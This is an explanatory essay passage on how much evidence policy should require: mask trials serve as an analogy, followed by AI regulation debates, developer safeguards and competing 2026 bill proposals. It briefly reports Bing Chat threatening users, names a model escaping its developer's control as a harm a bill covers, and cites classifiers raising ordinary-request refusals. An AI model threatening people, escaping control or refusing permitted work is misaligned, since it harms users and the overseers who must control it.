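Trials found much smaller effects, or none they could detect:

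- **Denmark, 2020.** Among 4,862 people who completed the trial, 1.8% of those advised to wear masks caught the virus, compared with 2.1% of the others. The result was compatible with anything from a 46% reduction to a 23% increase. The trial measured protection only for the wearer, although much of the case for masks was that they protect other people.
- **Bangladesh, 2020 to 2021.** In 600 villages with about 342,000 adults, free masks and encouragement raised mask-wearing from 13% to 42%. Confirmed infections with symptoms fell by about 9% (95% interval, 0% to 18%).
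- **Cochrane review, 2023.** Jefferson and colleagues pooled six trials with 13,919 people and estimated that masks multiplied laboratory-confirmed infections by 1.01, with an interval from 0.72 to 1.42.

Cochrane's editor-in-chief, Karla Soares-Weiser, said the review's results on masks were inconclusive and that some commentators had misinterpreted them as proof that masks don't work. The interval runs from 28% fewer infections to 42% more, which is too wide to show that masks are useless. Many people in the trials also didn't wear the masks, so the figures reflect the effect of encouraging masks more than that of wearing them.

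Greenhalgh's group had the better argument about what to do in April 2020, because no trial could have produced results in time and wearing a mask was a small burden. The defenders were right that the observational evidence was uncertain, since the huge effect in those studies did not appear in the trials. The Bangladesh trial also shows that researchers could test masks properly during the pandemic. The case for the emergency advice did not justify requiring young children to wear masks at school for a year or more, which was a much greater burden and left plenty of time to run a trial.

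### Evidence-based AI policy

The debate about regulating AI is also about how much a measure costs and how long a decision can wait. When Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed a safety bill for the largest AI models in 2024, he said that rules must be based on empirical evidence. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had written to him that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. The investor Martin Casado wanted governments to keep to existing law until researchers understood AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems.

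*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects these statements and argues that a high standard of evidence can make evidence harder to get. Companies decide what to disclose. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, and the company never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers also warn companies against writing down the dangers they notice, because the documents may be used against them in court. If a government acts only on documented harm, companies have a further reason not to document it.

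Evidence also accumulates unevenly. A model's openly prejudiced statements are easier to measure than subtle bias or effects on society, and there is no record of an unprecedented failure until it happens. Casper and colleagues mention the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose nine successful launches made it easier for engineers to discount warnings before the tenth.

They also compare recent statements about AI with what defenders of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used to say. In 1965, for instance, a cancer doctor told Congress not to act on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". The comparison shows how an industry can abuse a demand for evidence, but it doesn't show that the demand is unreasonable here. By 1965 there was very good evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, and the industry refused to accept it. For most AI catastrophes, comparable evidence does not exist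 yet.

The most useful part of the argument is its distinction between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient limits what food companies may sell. Process regulation governs how developers do their work, like a rule that food must carry a nutrition label. Casper and colleagues accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to hurry with process rules, because those rules produce the missing information.

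They list 15 such measures, including registering models, reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers, and having outsiders assess risks. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine as of February 2025, while the United Kingdom and the United States had each fully adopted one.

So the two sides disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. Bommasani and colleagues, one of the groups that Casper and colleagues criticise, asked for a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal" policies, and also called for registration and incident reporting. Casper and colleagues respond that the group gave regulators no particular role in these, and that five of its 17 members had not disclosed ties to companies. The undisclosed ties are a good reason to read the group's article carefully, but they don't refute the principle that more committal policies need stronger evidence. The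 expected-cost example supports this principle, since the expensive option needed a much higher probability of danger to justify it than the cheap one did.

Process rules can be burdensome, however. Casper and colleagues call the risk of some unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible", which is fair for registering a model, but an outside risk assessment takes scarce experts and may delay a release. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest developers have already promised to take many of these steps, though that argument is weaker for smaller companies.

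Substantive precautions can do far more harm, and the harm may be hard to see. The advice about babies' sleep, for example, was a precaution based on thin evidence, and it led to deaths. An AI model that could help an attacker may also help people find and repair weaknesses in software, so delaying the model also delays its use for defence. Casado's question about marginal risk is therefore a good one, but anyone who insists on an answer before any regulation is assuming that waiting is safe.

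### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and over 100 other experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" in deciding when to act on AI risks. AI's abilities change quickly, while evidence about its risks emerges slowly and is hard to interpret. A government that acts too early may entrench ineffective or harmful rules, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to a serious danger. *The AI evidence dilemma*, a commentary on the report, sums this up as a question of how much evidence we need before we act.

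AI is advancing much faster than political institutions act. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares these institutions to Treebeard, the Tolkien character who takes a full day to say hello. He writes that AI models could hardly program four years earlier and now do most of the programming at the leading AI companies.

Patience doesn't necessarily bring a government closer to an answer either, since developers may replace a model before its trial ends.

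Policymakers could reduce the dilemma by making early rules temporary, so that they lapse unless new evidence supports renewing them. But that evidence may not arrive, as has happened with provisional decisions in medicine. Biogen dropped its Alzheimer's drug aducanumab before completing the trial required by the drug's conditional approval. A temporary rule on AI would need someone with the money and access to gather the evidence before the rule expires.

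### Acting when tests can't rule out a danger

Two developers took precautions of this kind in 2025. That May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3. The company's rules required them for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain weapons such as biological ones. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic said it had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but could no longer clearly rule it out, as it had for every earlier model. It added classifiers that check conversations for dangerous biology in real time, and more than 100 security controls to make the model harder to steal.

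OpenAI did much the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the agent as having "High" biological capability and switched on the corresponding safeguards, although it said in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Both companies had reversed their own burden of proof. They would once have added the safeguards only if they had evidence of danger, but now they added them unless they had evidence of safety. This is easier to justify when the safeguards' drawbacks are small, and they seem to have been fairly small. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues (2025) found that an early version of Anthropic's classifiers raised the share of ordinary requests that the model refused by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed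 to run it by about 24%.

The Active Site trial, in which novices used mid-2025 models without safety filters, later provided a partial check on these decisions. A very large benefit to novices now looks improbable, so the safeguards may have prevented little harm by novices. However, the trial did not rule out a moderate benefit, and it did not cover skilled attackers. The result also does not show that the companies were wrong to act on what they knew in 2025.

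Since then, leading models have come to outscore experts on most biology benchmarks, so most of the tests that used to reassure developers no longer do. Some precautions also begin earlier, before a model exists. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, describes steps that the company has taken voluntarily. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.

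These delays go further than filters on a finished product, but Anthropic chose how long they last and can end them. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) quotes Amodei as conceding that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because one company's defection could put the public at risk.

### Who should have to prove what?

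A law has to specify who must produce the evidence and how strong it must be. Two proposals that came out of Anthropic in late 2026 differ greatly on both points. One is a draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the bill's terms. The other is the outline for legislation in Amodei's essay of 30 November.

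| | Leaked bill, October 2026 | Amodei's outline, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for blocking a model | A foreseeable and imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people | An "unacceptable risk to the public" |
| Who decides | A federal court, after a petition from the Commerce Department | The government, through a well-defined administrative process |
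| What they can block | A model's release or use | Commercial release, and training or use inside the company |
| Who tests the model | Evaluators who register with the Commerce Department | Government agencies or evaluators they license |

Under the leaked bill, the harm would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. Hashim (2026) adds in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the bill does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. A judge who followed the text literally would therefore weigh the expected harm of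 acting but not of failing to act.

The word "imminent" is a further problem. It suits a factory with a leaking gas tank, where an inspector can see that an accident is close. But a model that makes a biological attack somewhat more likely over several years may never pose an imminent risk, even if the expected harm is enormous. The bill's figures of $1 billion and 50 people set a minimum for how bad the harm must be, but not for how probable. If a court blocked a model only when the danger was more likely than not, that threshold would be close to right in the example above for a harm of $20 billion, and more than ten times too high for a harm of $200 billion.

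Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the draft by saying that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse. He also accepted that the bar must not be so high that the government never uses the power. The concern about abuse is reasonable, because an official could threaten to block a model to punish a company or extract a favour. A court that demands evidence makes such threats harder to use.

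Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, argues that the government should be able to block a model first and settle disputes later, because some mistakes with frontier AI can't be undone. He points out that US workplace safety law, which Cimino had offered as a comparison, already lets the government get a temporary restraining order without notice. In his view, the government already blocks first in practice, as it did with Anthropic's Fable 5, but in an improvised way that damaged relations with allies. He would prefer a formal procedure that lets a company quickly challenge a block in court.

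The example somewhat supports a short block followed by a hearing. Suppose a company plans to let anyone download the model, so that no safeguards will hold. A one-month block costs about $170 million. Even if the chance of danger is only 1%, the expected harm from release is $200 million. The block is therefore worth its cost if the hearing would reliably show whether the model is dangerous, but not if it would probably produce no new information.

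The facts that come out at a hearing depend on who holds the evidence. Mowshowitz notes that an evaluator chosen by the developer may be the government's only source of information from inside the company. Drug law addresses the same imbalance by requiring the manufacturer to show that a drug is safe and effective before selling it. The leaked bill would instead leave the Commerce Department to make the case against a model that the developer knows much better than the department does.

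Amodei's outline would narrow that gap by requiring risk assessments, tests, and embedded evaluators with roughly the same access as employees. But "unacceptable" is vaguer than the bill's thresholds, and officials could interpret it strictly or loosely. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Brockman, proposed capability limits on the same day. Developers would bear the burden of proof, because they would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit. If "adequate" meant proof that no catastrophe could happen, no developer could meet the standard, because passing tests cannot show that a risk is zero. Regulators would have to state in advance how much remaining risk they will accept and which tests would show that a model is below that level.
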